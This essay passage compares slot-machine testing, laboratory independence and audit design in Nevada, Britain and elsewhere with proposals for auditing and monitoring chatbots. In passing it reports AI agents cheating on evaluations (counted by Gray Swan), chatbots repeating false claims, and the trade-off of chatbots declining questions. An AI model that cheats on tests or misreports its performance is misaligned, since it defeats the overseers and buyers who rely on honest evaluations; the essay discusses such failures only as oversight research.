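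Once a year, an approved test house audits the companies responsible for having games tested. It takes a random sample of updates and checks whether the company classified them correctly as major or minor. According to the Gambling Commission, it also checks the list of games on offer and confirms that the company has effective RTP monitoring. Any problems the audit finds must stay in the report even if the company has since corrected them.

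### Faults that reached players

In August 2023 the gambling company DraftKings launched an online slot game in Connecticut called Deal or No Deal Banker's Bonanza, with an advertised RTP of nearly 95 percent. The game paid nothing for its first seven days because a file had not loaded properly. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reports that 522 people made more than 20,000 bets, worth nearly $24,000 in total, and won none of them.

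A player complained on the second day that the return to player (RTP) seemed wrong. DraftKings replied that all casino games are random, and told another customer that its games were regularly monitored for fairness. By 17 August, DraftKings had passed three complaints to the developer, White Hat Gaming, whose analysts found a problem with the RTP settings. Three days later, DraftKings was still telling a customer that nothing was wrong with the game. When a big spender sent a video of his losing streak, the company froze his account and referred him to a gambling addiction hotline, according to Front Office Sports' *DraftKings Hit With $19K Fine For Unwinnable Connecticut Slot Game*.

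White Hat fixed the game on 22 August, and DraftKings had refunded everyone by 29 August without telling them why. Neither company informed the state's Department of Consumer Protection until the department asked on 31 August. The department fined DraftKings $19,000 and White Hat $3,500. DraftKings must also send the department reports showing that new games have an RTP above zero, according to Morris (2024), in *DraftKings hit with $22,500 fine for online slot game*.

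The press reports do not mention whether a laboratory had certified the game, but a laboratory that tested a correctly loaded copy would have found nothing wrong. Live monitoring should have caught the fault almost at once. Players were making about 120 spins an hour, and if one spin in five normally wins something, the chance of 100 losing spins in a row is about 1 in 5 billion.

*Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (Ritchie, 2025) is a British case about a game that an independent agency had tested. In October 2020, Corrine Durber played Wild Hatter on the Paddy Power website. The wheel on her screen stopped at a "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71, but the company paid her £20,265.14 because the random number generator had selected the smaller "Daily Jackpot". The game's host had accidentally swapped the two prizes on the wheel when it changed the animations on 1 September.

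Durber complained the same evening. Five days later the company knew about the error, which had by then affected 14 plays over 48 days. The company admitted that the 2019 test, which had found a return to player (RTP) of over 92 percent, could not detect a fault in the animations. It reported the incident to the Gambling Commission and received no response. Durber sued, and in March 2025 the High Court ruled that she was entitled to the whole jackpot, according to the BBC's *Gardener wins case against Paddy Power over £1m prize*.

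In Britain, companies test their own games against some standards, including game speed. Since October 2021, online slots have had to leave at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the next. In May 2025 the supplier Stakelogic found that Tiger Temple 88 took only 1.97 seconds. It left the game online for two days until it had a fix, then reported the fault. After the Gambling Commission asked questions, Stakelogic retested all its British games and found 15 more that were too fast, mostly by a few hundredths of a second. Some breaches dated back to 2021. Its staff had been timing games with a stopwatch. Stakelogic paid £122,835 in place of a fine, according to the Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV Public Statement* (2026).

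Ontario's regulator, AGCO, fined Great Canadian Entertainment C$120,000 after finding 40 cases of revoked or unapproved software in banknote readers at four casinos between 20 February and 15 March 2025. AGCO did not say in its announcement who first noticed the problem. A software signature check can find this kind of fault if it covers the banknote reader as well as the game.

RTP monitoring could have detected only the Connecticut fault. Wild Hatter paid the prizes that its random number generator had selected, and neither a game's speed nor the software that reads banknotes affects its RTP. So even in gambling, players' complaints and regulators' questions reveal faults that the meters do not detect.

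### Sampling conversations after release

A chatbot auditor could randomly sample conversations from a live service and check them against the certified standard. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a conversation may reveal an illness or a plan to leave a spouse, which is more sensitive than the stake and prize in a betting record.

The provider could ask users for permission, but this would distort the sample. Suppose 5 percent of conversations are about medicines. If 20 percent of the people in those conversations and 60 percent of everyone else agree to an audit, medicines will make up only 1.7 percent of the sample. The auditor could correct the proportions by drawing more of the medical conversations, but the sample would still be skewed if the people who refused had asked riskier questions.

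It might be better to remove names from the conversations and run an automated grader on the provider's computers, so that people read only the flagged conversations and a small sample of the rest. If they found no failures in 300 unflagged conversations, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such conversations contained a failure. Stronger assurance would require strangers to read many more private conversations.

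Tracking complaints doesn't further reduce users' privacy, and a change in their number can reveal a problem even if most victims never complain. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 10,000 conversations about fees a day, misstates the fee in 1 in 1,000, and one in 50 of the affected customers complains. The bank receives an average of one complaint every five days. If an update makes the error ten times as common, it receives two a day. But this works only for failures that users recognise. A bank customer eventually sees a different fee on a statement, while someone who receives bad advice about a medicine may never connect it with any harm that follows.

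### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first, resembles a field test. No published AI proposal appears to adopt Nevada's field test rules. A 180-day ban on changes would not suit a company like OpenAI, which changed the models or settings behind ChatGPT about every three weeks. But a chatbot trial could be much shorter, because evidence accumulates quickly on a large service. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, 1 percent of its users would produce a million of them.

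Suppose each version handles a million conversations a day, and the old version fails in 10 of them and the new one in 20. After one day, the difference could easily be chance. After four days, the counts would be about 40 and 80, which would be convincing evidence. Because both versions run on the same days, an unusual event in the news would affect both. But a grader would have to screen all eight million conversations for the right kind of failure. GPT-4o's trial showed that users' approval can't replace that screening.

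A short trial would also miss harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for company. Other Nevada rules would be easier to apply to language models. Providers could tell users that they are trying an unfinished version, as casinos do under New Innovation Beta, and leave their own employees' conversations out of the results.

### Repeated audits of live chatbots

An auditor can also question a chatbot through an ordinary account, without access to anyone's private conversations. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has done this repeatedly since 2024. It asks the leading chatbots about false claims circulating online and records whether each chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer.

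Chatbots repeated the false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The rate may have risen partly because developers had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and given them web access, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out. Declining to answer keeps a chatbot from repeating a falsehood, but it also makes the chatbot less useful.

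The monthly figures make the annual comparison look less reliable. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a rate of only 20 percent in July 2025, so most of the apparent rise over a year happened in a single month. NewsGuard's fail rate, which also counts refusals to answer, had fallen from 40 percent in June to 25 percent in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within two months. The choice of claims to test is a more likely cause, because some falsehoods are much harder to spot than others.

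In a January 2026 audit, 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). With only ten claims, the rate is likely to swing widely between rounds. Suppose the share of chatbots that fall for a claim varies between claims with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average over ten claims then has a standard error of 9.5 points, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce a change of 15 points. Testing more chatbots would not help much, but using 90 claims would cut the standard error of the difference to about 4.5 points.

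A regulator could make the rounds more comparable by secretly reusing some questions from one round to the next. It would also need to record the exact version of each chatbot. In describing its May 2026 audit, NewsGuard named ChatGPT-5.2, although OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 in April, and gave no version for the other ten chatbots. A buyer could not tell whether the results applied to the product then on sale.

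A failure rate also means little without a comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on an experiment with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with web search. The headline called the chatbots' performance surprisingly good, although earlier audits, which used similar claims but did not include web search, had found a similar range of failure rates. The comparison matters to a regulator because a person who can't use a chatbot will usually look for the answer somewhere else.

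### Incident reports

Some AI developers already have a legal duty to report serious incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

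These duties cover much rarer and more serious events than the British rule on payout faults. Neither law would require a bank to report that its chatbot had misquoted a fee to a thousand customers. The advantage of British-style reporting is that small faults can expose a weak testing process before it misses a serious one. A chatbot regulator could likewise ask how each fault passed the company's tests and any outside ones, and use the answers to improve the tests for every company.

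Reporting deadlines are less strict than they look, because they usually run from when the company learns of or confirms the problem. A company that dismisses complaints, as DraftKings did, can therefore delay its deadline. The regulator needs its own channel for complaints and the power to ask for data before the company admits a fault.

### No agreed meter for a bad answer

A casino's metering system records what players bet and what each machine pays out, and nobody has to judge individual spins. A chatbot provider can count its conversations just as easily, but it has no agreed way to count the bad answers. NewsGuard counts repeated falsehoods and Gray Swan counts cheating by agents, so their results cannot be combined into one rate.

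The nearest thing to a live meter is the number of answers that a provider's automatic filters flag. A rise in flagged content led OpenAI to withdraw its update to o4-mini within a week. A stricter filter flags more answers even if the model has not changed, but a regulator could fix this by running one unchanged filter on every version. The count would still omit failures that the filter doesn't recognise.

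A narrow chatbot can have a meter that counts its mistakes. The bank's software could compare every fee that its chatbot quotes with the published fee list. Suppose the bot has 10,000 conversations about fees a day and normally makes two mistakes. If the bank set an alarm for seven or more mistakes in a day, a bot working normally would trigger it less than twice a year on average. A bot that had deteriorated to the permitted limit of ten mistakes a day would have an 87 percent chance of triggering it on the first day.

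The bank's meter would still miss some errors, much as Wild Hatter's payout figures could not show that the wheel was wrong. If the bot quoted the right fee for a type of account the customer didn't have, the figure would match the list and the alarm wouldn't go off. The bank would probably learn of the mistake when the customer complained.

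## Who pays the laboratories, and whether they stay independent

A laboratory that finds a fault in a slot machine delays a sale for the company that hired it. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's Regulation 14, the manufacturer or operator pays all of the laboratory's fees and agrees on the amount with the laboratory, without the state. The manufacturer also chooses which registered laboratory to hire, so a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one.

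The risk is laboratory capture, in which a laboratory gradually comes to serve the companies it tests instead of the regulator and the public. This can happen without bribery, since a tester may give a regular customer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result. Nevada has more reason to worry about this now that the laboratory is usually the only outsider that reads a machine's source code.

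### How Nevada gave up its own testing

Nevada was still testing new games in its own laboratory, opened in Las Vegas in 2007, when the legislature passed Assembly Bill 279 in 2011. The bill allowed private laboratories to do the work. The Nevada Gaming Commission's rules for them took effect in May 2012, and on 1 July the state stopped testing products before approval.

Mark Lipparelli, then chairman of the Nevada Gaming Control Board, gave money as the main reason for outsourcing slot testing. He says in Vegas Inc's *Nevada's outsourcing of slot testing likely to benefit manufacturers* that budget cuts had left the state unable to train its staff to keep up with new technology or to hire more experts. Private laboratories could take over the routine testing of new slot games, which filled most of the state laboratory's time, and free the state's engineers to study the complicated systems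 behind the games. *Nevada moving toward letting private labs test new casino games* (Velotta, 2012) reports that officials also expected a rush of applications from Internet gambling companies.

Manufacturers wanted to sell their products sooner. Most other states already accepted private tests, so a company that sold a machine across the country had to pay for a second test in Nevada. Casino Vendors' *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears* (2012) reports that the slot machine maker WMS had lowered its earnings forecasts over several quarters and blamed slow approvals in Nevada and other places. But Vegas Inc notes that private laboratories were not necessarily faster or cheaper than the state's.

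The industry that would pay the laboratories thus supported the change. Lipparelli had been an executive at the slot machine maker Bally before joining the Board. About 30 industry representatives came to the first public workshop on the new rules, and nobody objected. Craig Dalebout, an auditor at the Board, was one of the few critics. He wrote to legislators as a private citizen, warning that the state would lose control of the companies if it only oversaw other people's tests, and that its skilled workers would leave.

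The change went further than Lipparelli had first described. In 2011 he wanted the state laboratory to keep the harder jobs, such as Internet and mobile gambling. In his May 2012 notice to licensees, he gave those to private laboratories too, according to Gaming Laboratories International (2012).

Nevada also lost a useful statistic when private laboratories took over testing. Lipparelli said that 10 to 15 percent of the equipment brought to the state laboratory failed. After the change, the state would in theory see only products that had passed. If the failure rate inside the private laboratories then fell to 5 percent, the state could not tell from its own work whether products had improved or tests had become less strict. A chatbot regulator that relied on private evaluators would benefit from keeping a small public laboratory, if only to repeat some of their tests.

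### A market with two large laboratories

Nevada began with two private laboratories, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) and BMM, and the same two companies appear almost everywhere. North Carolina approved them in January 2024 and was still accepting applications from others, according to the North Carolina State Lottery Commission's *Commission approves two testing laboratories* (2024). The Illinois Gaming Board's *Independent Testing Laboratories* lists them and one more, Eclipse Compliance Testing. Britain's list is longer, partly because the Gambling Commission's *Approved Test Houses* (2026) has separate entries for BMM's South African and Spanish companies and for GLI's American, European and African ones.

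A list of approved laboratories doesn't show how much work each one does, so the market could be more or less concentrated than the list suggests. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) is large. In *Working with Regulators* (2020), it reports having more than 1,300 employees and working for regulators in more than 475 jurisdictions.

Size can protect a laboratory's independence, because losing one customer hurts a large company less, but it also makes the laboratory hard to punish. Suppose a laboratory can keep a customer worth $1 million by approving a faulty system, and the regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out. A $150,000 fine would not deter the laboratory, because the expected cost is only $15,000, but losing a registration worth $50 million would, because the expected cost is $5 million. The Chair of the Board can revoke a registration, but if two laboratories share most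 of the work, closing one would leave manufacturers waiting for the other. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would need several private regulators for the same reason.

GLI also writes technical standards that many regulators adopt, and tests products against them. This gives small regulators detailed standards that they could not afford to write. But GLI earns money from testing, and its guide to software changes calls for yearly recertification. That requirement has a good technical reason, and nothing suggests that GLI wrote it for the income. Still, a regulator without its own engineers would struggle to recognise a requirement that mainly benefited laboratories, or a missing one that mainly benefited their customers. Nevada has less of this problem because it writes its own standards.

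### Nevada's safeguards

Regulation 14 leaves the choice of laboratory and the fee to the manufacturer and tries to control the consequences.

| Rule in Nevada | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No financial interest in any manufacturer, distributor or operator | A tester or owner who profits when the product sells | The laboratory still earns fees from the manufacturer |
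| No part in designing or programming games | A laboratory marking its own work | The laboratory may sell other advice |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories | Incompetent testing | A competent laboratory can still be lenient |
| The Board approves the test methods and every revision | A laboratory quietly dropping a difficult test | Judgement in borderline cases |
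| A one-year bar on some work by new staff who came from the industry | People certifying products they helped to make | Their former employer's other products |
| Immediate and unrestricted access for the Board | A laboratory hiding poor work | The Board needs staff who can recognise poor work |
| A statement signed under penalty of perjury | Knowingly false certificates | Honest mistakes, since the signer vouches only to the best of the laboratory's knowledge |
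| A duty to report improper pressure | Threats and favours from a manufacturer | A dissatisfied customer can leave without giving a reason |

Some less obvious rules matter as much. A laboratory must ask the Board's technical staff about any doubtful interpretation of the rules, so it cannot settle the doubt in its customer's favour. Its own employees must do the testing unless the Chair permits otherwise. If it learns of a material problem in a product it has certified, it must tell the Board at once, even if that would embarrass the laboratory and its customer.

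Accreditation alone gives a laboratory more freedom than Nevada does. UKAS (2026), Britain's national accreditation body, lets GLI's British company update its accredited test methods and add technically equivalent ones within set limits. Nevada's Board must approve each revision before a laboratory may use it for a Nevada certificate. Accreditation is therefore a good check on a laboratory's competence, but the Board's approval is a better way to check that it does the work the public needs.

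The ban on design work is harder to apply than it sounds. In a brochure, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI, 2019) offers suppliers "pre-compliance testing", in which its staff look for faults before the official test. GLI recommends involving them while the supplier is still defining and designing the product, and says this raises the share of products that pass the first time.

Finding faults early helps both players and suppliers, but telling a manufacturer that its game breaks a rule often comes close to telling it how to fix the game. Nevada lets a laboratory sell consulting only if the advice does not suggest, even indirectly, how to design or program the product. GLI's brochure shows that a laboratory has a commercial reason to work near that limit. It does not show that GLI broke Nevada's rule, because GLI sells its services around the world.

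None of the rules requires a laboratory to report a product that fails, although the Board can ask for any information it wants. A regulator that wanted to count failed attempts could require laboratories to register every test before starting it and to report the result.

### The laboratory that Nevada fined

In July 2018 the Nevada Gaming Commission accepted a settlement with GLI over Pulse Arena, a system made by Interblock, a manufacturer of electronic table games. Pulse Arena was meant to analyse revenue from tables and slot machines alongside IGT Advantage, another company's cashless betting system. GLI admitted that it had certified the product without the required independent testing, according to the Nevada Appeal's *Nevada imposes $150,000 fine on New Jersey company*. It had not checked whether Pulse Arena worked with IGT Advantage.

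*Nevada Gaming Commission Fines New Jersey-Based Company $150,000* (Roedel, 2018) reports that GLI had also helped the developer improve parts of the system before certifying it. The case therefore involved a missing test and the kind of role in product development that the design rule exists to prevent. Accreditation and the threat of a perjury charge did not prevent it.

GLI paid $150,000, agreed to up to three inspections a year, and stayed in the Nevada market. KNPR's *Gaming Testing Company Agrees To Settlement In Control Board Case* (2018) puts the payment at $125,000. Even the larger sum is about $115 for each person GLI employed two years later.

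According to KNPR, this was the first time Nevada had disciplined an independent laboratory. One case in six years might mean that laboratories rarely break the rules, or that the Board rarely finds out when they do. Rechecking certificates chosen at random would help settle the question. If 20 of a laboratory's 200 certificates were unsound, rechecking 20 at random would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming the recheck caught every unsound certificate in the sample.

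### Insiders who rigged the machines

Public employment would not have removed every risk. Ron Harris worked for years as a technician in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's electronics division, where his job was to catch cheats. He created a program that altered slot machine chips to raise a player's chance of a jackpot, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. Business Insider's *9 scandals that rocked the gambling industry* reports that he rigged about 30 machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence, and that his accomplices won hundreds of thousands of dollars.

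A test before approval could not have caught a change that Harris made afterwards. Playing the altered machine probably would not have exposed it either. If the trigger were a particular sequence of ten bets, each of one, two or three coins, a tester betting at random would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of hitting it in any given ten bets. Comparing the chip with an approved copy would work much better, but only if somebody other than Harris supplied the copy and the comparison tool.

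The scheme ended in New Jersey in January 1995, when Harris and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, tried to win a $100,000 keno jackpot at an Atlantic City casino, allegedly using confidential information about the game's software, according to the State of New Jersey's *Reid E. McNeal*. Police arrested them, and the Board fired Harris within days. Harris later pleaded guilty to four counts of slot cheating in Nevada and received a seven-year prison term.

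Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, did something similar to American lotteries. The association supplied random number generators to state lotteries, and Tipton wrote software for the generators. His code made the draws predictable on three dates a year if two other conditions were met. Friends and relatives claimed prizes in several states, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

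Investigators said someone had installed the code on one machine after a security firm audited the machine. If so, the auditors examined an unaltered copy of the software, and a later comparison of software signatures could have revealed the change. If the code had already been there, statistical tests would probably have missed it. A laboratory that ran draws on 20 randomly chosen days would have only a 15 percent chance of including one of the three dates, even if the code had required no other conditions.

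Who paid the testers made no difference in either case. Harris was on the state's payroll, and Tipton worked for an association of lotteries. Both men could change the software and knew how to avoid the checks. The best defence is to divide the work so that nobody can both alter a program and vouch for it. An AI evaluator would need to divide its work in a similar way, since an employee who knew the hidden test questions could sell them to a developer.

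### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have their pollution audited each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as slot machine manufacturers choose and pay their testing laboratories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

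The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the others as they were. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

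Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings.

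The drop in pollution shows that honest audits changed what the factories did as well as what the auditors wrote. But Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or the bonus. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part might see a much smaller improvement.

Gaming laboratories have less room to distort their results than Gujarat's auditors had, because a slot machine's return to player (RTP) is the same whoever calculates it, whereas a chimney's emissions change from hour to hour. If a laboratory reported a false RTP, the proof would be in its file. The temptation is greater in work that is harder to repeat, such as deciding how thoroughly to read the code, and in tests that the laboratory might skip, as GLI did with Interblock's system.

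An evaluation of a language model is closer to the factory audit, because its result depends on which conversations the evaluator samples and what the graders count as a failure. A regulator could look for the pattern the researchers found in Gujarat. Suppose a chatbot passes a test if it makes no more than four mistakes. If each chatbot averages four mistakes per test, honest testing would produce exactly four about 20 percent of the time and five about 16 percent of the time. The regulator should question a laboratory whose reports contain many fours and hardly any fives.

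### Who pays AI evaluators

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) compares the companies that check AI systems with the auditors and rating agencies of financial markets. In theory, an auditor with many clients stays honest because helping one of them cheat would bring in one fee and endanger all the others. This works only if the public eventually learns about bad audits and no single client is too valuable to lose.

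Langenbucher finds different weaknesses in the established firms and the start-ups that audit AI. Established accounting and law firms have reputations to protect, but may sell consulting to the companies whose AI they check. Start-ups have little reputation to lose, so they may rationally give generous certificates to win business. The firms with the most experience of auditing and those with the most experience of AI may therefore both have reasons to be lenient.

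Vague standards make leniency easier. Experts still disagree about what makes an AI system fair or explainable, so an evaluator can choose the more generous definition and please its customer without lying. Financial auditors have less room to do this because they share a settled understanding of terms such as "going concern". A Nevada laboratory also has less freedom because the state sets the minimum return to player and approves the test methods. Until a chatbot standard is equally specific, a ban on financial interests will do little to make evaluations independent.

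Some AI laws already contain independence rules. New York City requires independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. According to Langenbucher, the auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial stake in its vendor or the employer, but needs no licence. The EU's AI Act is stricter with notified bodies, the organisations that governments accredit to assess high-risk AI systems. They must be independent of both the provider and its competitors, and they may not offer consulting that could compromise their judgement.

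The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Some providers of biometric systems must use a notified body, and other providers may opt to use one, but in either case the provider can generally choose which one. Illinois will likewise let AI developers choose their auditors when its audit requirement begins in 2028. Like Nevada's rules, these laws regulate the evaluator's other interests but leave the main conflict of interest in place.

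A legislature could copy the Gujarat system instead. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign an evaluator from an approved list and have a second evaluator recheck part of the work. The rechecks would have to be larger than in Gujarat, where a second reading at the chimney could expose a false report. Suppose an evaluator marks 10,000 conversations with a medical chatbot, finds 14 dangerous answers and reports only four. A second evaluator who marked a random 5 percent of the conversations would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten hidden failures. Marking a random quarter would raise the chance to 94 percent and take about 83 hours at two minutes per conversation.

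Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators, and few organisations can examine the most advanced models. A bar on people who recently worked for a developer could exclude many experts. Nevada's narrower rule, which keeps new staff away only from products they worked on, would be more practical at first. Many more firms could evaluate ordinary chatbots, such as one that answers questions about bank fees, so a regulator could start random assignment with those.

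### Who grants access

An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even if somebody else pays. Langenbucher describes the range of access that auditors may have. With black-box access, they can only query the system and study its answers. With white-box access, they can examine the weights, training data and training procedures and run the model in a controlled environment. Anything in between is grey-box access.

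A developer that grants deeper access voluntarily can withdraw it from an evaluator whose last report was unwelcome. Losing access may worry the evaluator more than losing a fee, because it can't do the work without it. Free computing credits, such as those METR has received from OpenAI, create a similar dependence. Nevada avoids this problem by requiring manufacturers to provide source code for certification. A manufacturer can switch laboratories, but the new laboratory must see the code too.

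A certifier may need access to a manufacturer's records as well as its product. PIP, a French manufacturer, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medically approved kind. It had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, and women who received the implants later sued TÜV. One plaintiff argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

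In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body, which certifies medical devices, had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test individual implants or read the manufacturer's business records. Langenbucher recounts that German courts then cleared TÜV, the certifier in the case, while French courts found it negligent over the same conduct. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers. An AI evaluator that tests only the model a developer hands over could make the same mistake as TÜV, because the developer might sell a different one. The evaluator therefore also needs access to the serving logs.

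Some lawyers would strengthen certifiers' incentives by making them pay for harm from faulty products even if they had been careful. Langenbucher opposes this for AI. AI standards are so vague that insurers could not easily price the risk, and nervous evaluators would demand precautions that did little good. Evaluators also see only part of a system and cannot control how a company uses it. These are good reasons not to hold an evaluator liable for every harm, but they are much weaker when an evaluator signs off on a test it never ran, as GLI did.

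### Who may publish

Nevada's laboratories must keep what they learn confidential, but oversight is still possible because the Board receives the report on every product a manufacturer submits. When no regulator receives the results of an AI evaluation, confidentiality lets the developer control what the public hears.

Even honest evaluations can mislead when the developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a chatbot makes ten mistakes in 10,000 conversations on average, and the developer commissions five separate tests of 10,000 conversations each. The results will differ by chance, and the best of the five will typically show about six mistakes. If the developer publishes only that one, buyers will think the chatbot is considerably better than it is.

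New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to post a summary of the latest bias audit on their websites. Langenbucher proposes, more generally, that evaluators publish their methods and testing standards. Each company's result would appear as a short certificate or score, without the details of how the company achieved it. Buyers could then see what a certificate covered, and rival evaluators could criticise and improve the methods.

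If evaluators published their methods, they would lose some of their advantage over competitors, and the industry might settle on a poor method too early. Langenbucher accepts both drawbacks because an opaque certificate gives the public no way to discover that an evaluator has failed. An evaluator of chatbots would have to keep its current test questions secret, as Pasfield proposes. It could still publish its sampling method, scoring guide, number of failures and error bars, and release old questions once it had replaced them.

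## Whether a certificate covers the harms that matter

Even an honest and well-paid laboratory checks only what the standard requires. For a slot machine, that is mainly whether the odds are as stated and the prizes are correct, so a machine can pass every test and still take more money than its player can afford to lose.

### What Nevada means by safety

Regulation 14 warns that approval does not certify a device's safety, which probably refers to physical hazards such as electric shocks rather than to gambling addiction. The regulation doesn't define safety, but the Nevada Gaming Control Board uses the word in its technical standards, where a machine must not present "a physical safety, mechanical, electrical, or fire hazard". Until February 2026, a separate standard headed "Safety" dealt with the same dangers. It treated a leakage current above one milliampere as potentially hazardous,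 according to a marked-up draft from the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2026).

A few of Nevada's rules protect players from harms other than wrong odds or fire. The Nevada Gaming Commission bans themes based on products marketed mainly to people under 21. Since February 2026, a machine may not turn on automatic play by default or start it when a player holds down a button. But the Board's standard for gaming devices sets no minimum spin time or maximum stake.

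Nevada does not let a machine change its odds based on how much money it has already kept, but it does let the machine use facts about players, such as how often they gamble and how much they bet, to choose which games to offer them. A casino could therefore steer its heaviest gamblers towards its fastest games, even though each of those games would be fair.

Britain's rules mention harmful design but don't require an outsider to test for it. The Gambling Commission's testing strategy lists the risk that companies design products "to exploit or encourage problem gambling behaviour". Companies test their own games for this before release, where appropriate, and also test their own tools for limiting gambling. The tests that an outside laboratory must carry out are mainly for fairness.

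### An honest game can cost more than a worse one

Players can't tell from return to player (RTP) alone how much they will lose in an evening. The average loss per hour is the stake times the number of spins per hour times the share of each bet the house keeps. Some invented examples show how much the stake and the number of spins matter.

| RTP | Spins per hour | Stake | Average loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
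| 90 percent | 600 | £1 | £60 |
| 95 percent | 1,440 | £1 | £72 |
| 95 percent | 1,440 | £2 | £144 |
| 95 percent | 1,440 | £5 | £360 |

The second game has better odds than the first but costs more because it is faster. Even if a laboratory correctly certified the RTP of all four games, a player who chose by RTP could still pick one of the most expensive.

### The near misses of the late 1980s

Nevada once decided that a machine was misleading even though its odds were fair. The company Universal made slot machines that first determined at random whether the player had won. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) reports from the hearing transcripts that if the player had lost, the program displayed a losing combination chosen from a table. These combinations often had high-paying symbols on the payline, the line where winning symbols must land.

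Suppose a jackpot needs three sevens, and each reel should show a seven one time in 20. Exactly two sevens would then appear on the payline in about one spin in 140. A program like Universal's could make players believe they kept coming close by showing two sevens in one out of ten losing spins, without changing the chance of a jackpot or the RTP.

Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, argued that all slot machines contained near misses of some kind. A competitor, International Game Technology (IGT), admitted that its own machines had "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, but said it had not interfered with the payline itself. Ed Allen, who headed the electronics staff at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, gave a more precise reason for treating Universal differently. He said a patient player should be able to work out the odds of a jackpot by counting how often each winning symbol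 lands on the payline, but that this calculation gave the wrong answer on Universal's machines.

The Nevada Gaming Commission voted four to one against Universal. The commission's order covered nearly 10 percent of the state's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal had until the end of the year to alter the machines, and casinos could keep using them in the meantime. Robert Peccole, who cast the dissenting vote, objected that the commission was declaring the machines basically illegal and then leaving them in front of the public for months.

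The decision didn't prohibit IGT's kind of near miss. Harrigan illustrates it with a virtual reel of 72 stops, on which the designer has put five blank stops on each side of the highest-paying symbol. Whenever one of those ten blanks lands on the payline, the player sees the top symbol just above or below it. The symbol therefore appears next to the payline ten times as often as it lands on it. The draw is random, and Allen's patient player would calculate the right odds from a tally, but most players don't keep one.

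IGT had opposed this practice before adopting it. At a hearing in 1983, its lawyer, Ray Pike, called such symbols "false advertising" but said that if the state allowed them, IGT would certainly want to offer them too, because they gave a competitive advantage. Bally likewise called virtual reels in general misleading but planned to build them if customers wanted them. A company that dislikes a manipulative feature may still copy it if the standard permits it and competitors profit from it.

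### What remains of the ruling

After the Universal case, Nevada banned any "variable secondary decision" that affects the result shown to the player. The ban still appears in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015), a draft that rewrote the minimum standards for gaming devices. A later draft from the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) shows that the regulation no longer contained the ban when the state began its latest revision, so the Commission probably removed it in 2015.

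Other rules now partly serve the same purpose. A machine must display the outcome accurately and without misleading the player. Any reel symbol visible to the player must be available for random selection, unless the game's rules specify otherwise. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Policies for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2012) explains that this gives every player the same opportunity to obtain each combination. If a player picks one of several boxes in a bonus game, the machine may not then reveal a losing result that the player could never have received. The ban on words such as "Due" also covers "Ready to Hit".

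The rule on symbols would not by itself stop Universal's method, because every symbol in the table could also come up in a fair draw. A regulator would have to argue that the display was misleading. The symbol rule also does not prevent a designer from surrounding a jackpot symbol with blanks. Ontario's 2007 draft standards limited this on single-line games by allowing a jackpot symbol to appear next to the payline at most 12 times for each time it landed on the payline. Harrigan's example, with a ratio of ten, would have passed. Australia and New Zealand had a broader rule that the display must not improperly indicate a near miss.

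Ontario's limit would be easier for a laboratory to apply, since it only has to count stops on the reel. But somebody first has to choose the number, and 12 is hard to defend without knowing how near misses affect players.

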